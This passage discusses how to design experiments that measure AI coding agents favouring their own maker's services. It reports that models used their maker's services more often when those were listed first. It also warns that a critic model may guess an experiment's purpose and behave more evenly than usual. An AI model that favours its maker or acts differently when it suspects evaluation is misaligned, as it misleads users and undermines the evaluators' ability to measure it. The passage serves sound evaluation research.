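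The prompts can also reveal the purpose of the experiment. A critic that sees four copies of the invoice script with four company names in one conversation may guess that purpose and treat the companies more evenly than it normally would. Each review should therefore be in a new conversation, with unrelated tasks mixed in. Only the provider critic and the auditor should be asked about the choice of company.

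If a prompt lists the alternatives, researchers need to rotate the order. Catal and colleagues told the models that the order was arbitrary, but in a test with four models working as agents, the models used their own maker's services in 67.3% of files when those services were listed first and 30.2% when they were listed last.

The researchers can find out whether review changes company A's share by comparing the arms, without deciding what that share should be. But to say that review made the choice fairer, they need a standard of fairness. An even split is a natural standard for the prepared tasks, where the companies are equally good by design, but it suits real projects less well. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* rejects it for libraries on the grounds that real alternatives are rarely equally suitable. That study plans to test whether one library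 receives more than half of the choices at most decision points, and whether the same library leads across two tools and two programming languages. These tests measure how concentrated the choices are, but they can't show that the concentration is unfair, because a library could lead everywhere by being the best one.

Researchers can also use models from companies that sell none of the services as the standard, but the result can depend on which models they pick. When Catal and colleagues tried every combination of their three comparison models, Gemini 2.5 Flash always favoured Google in single programs, by 13.3 to 28.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result ranged from −10.0 to +4.8 points, so the same programs could show either an aversion to Google or a preference for it.
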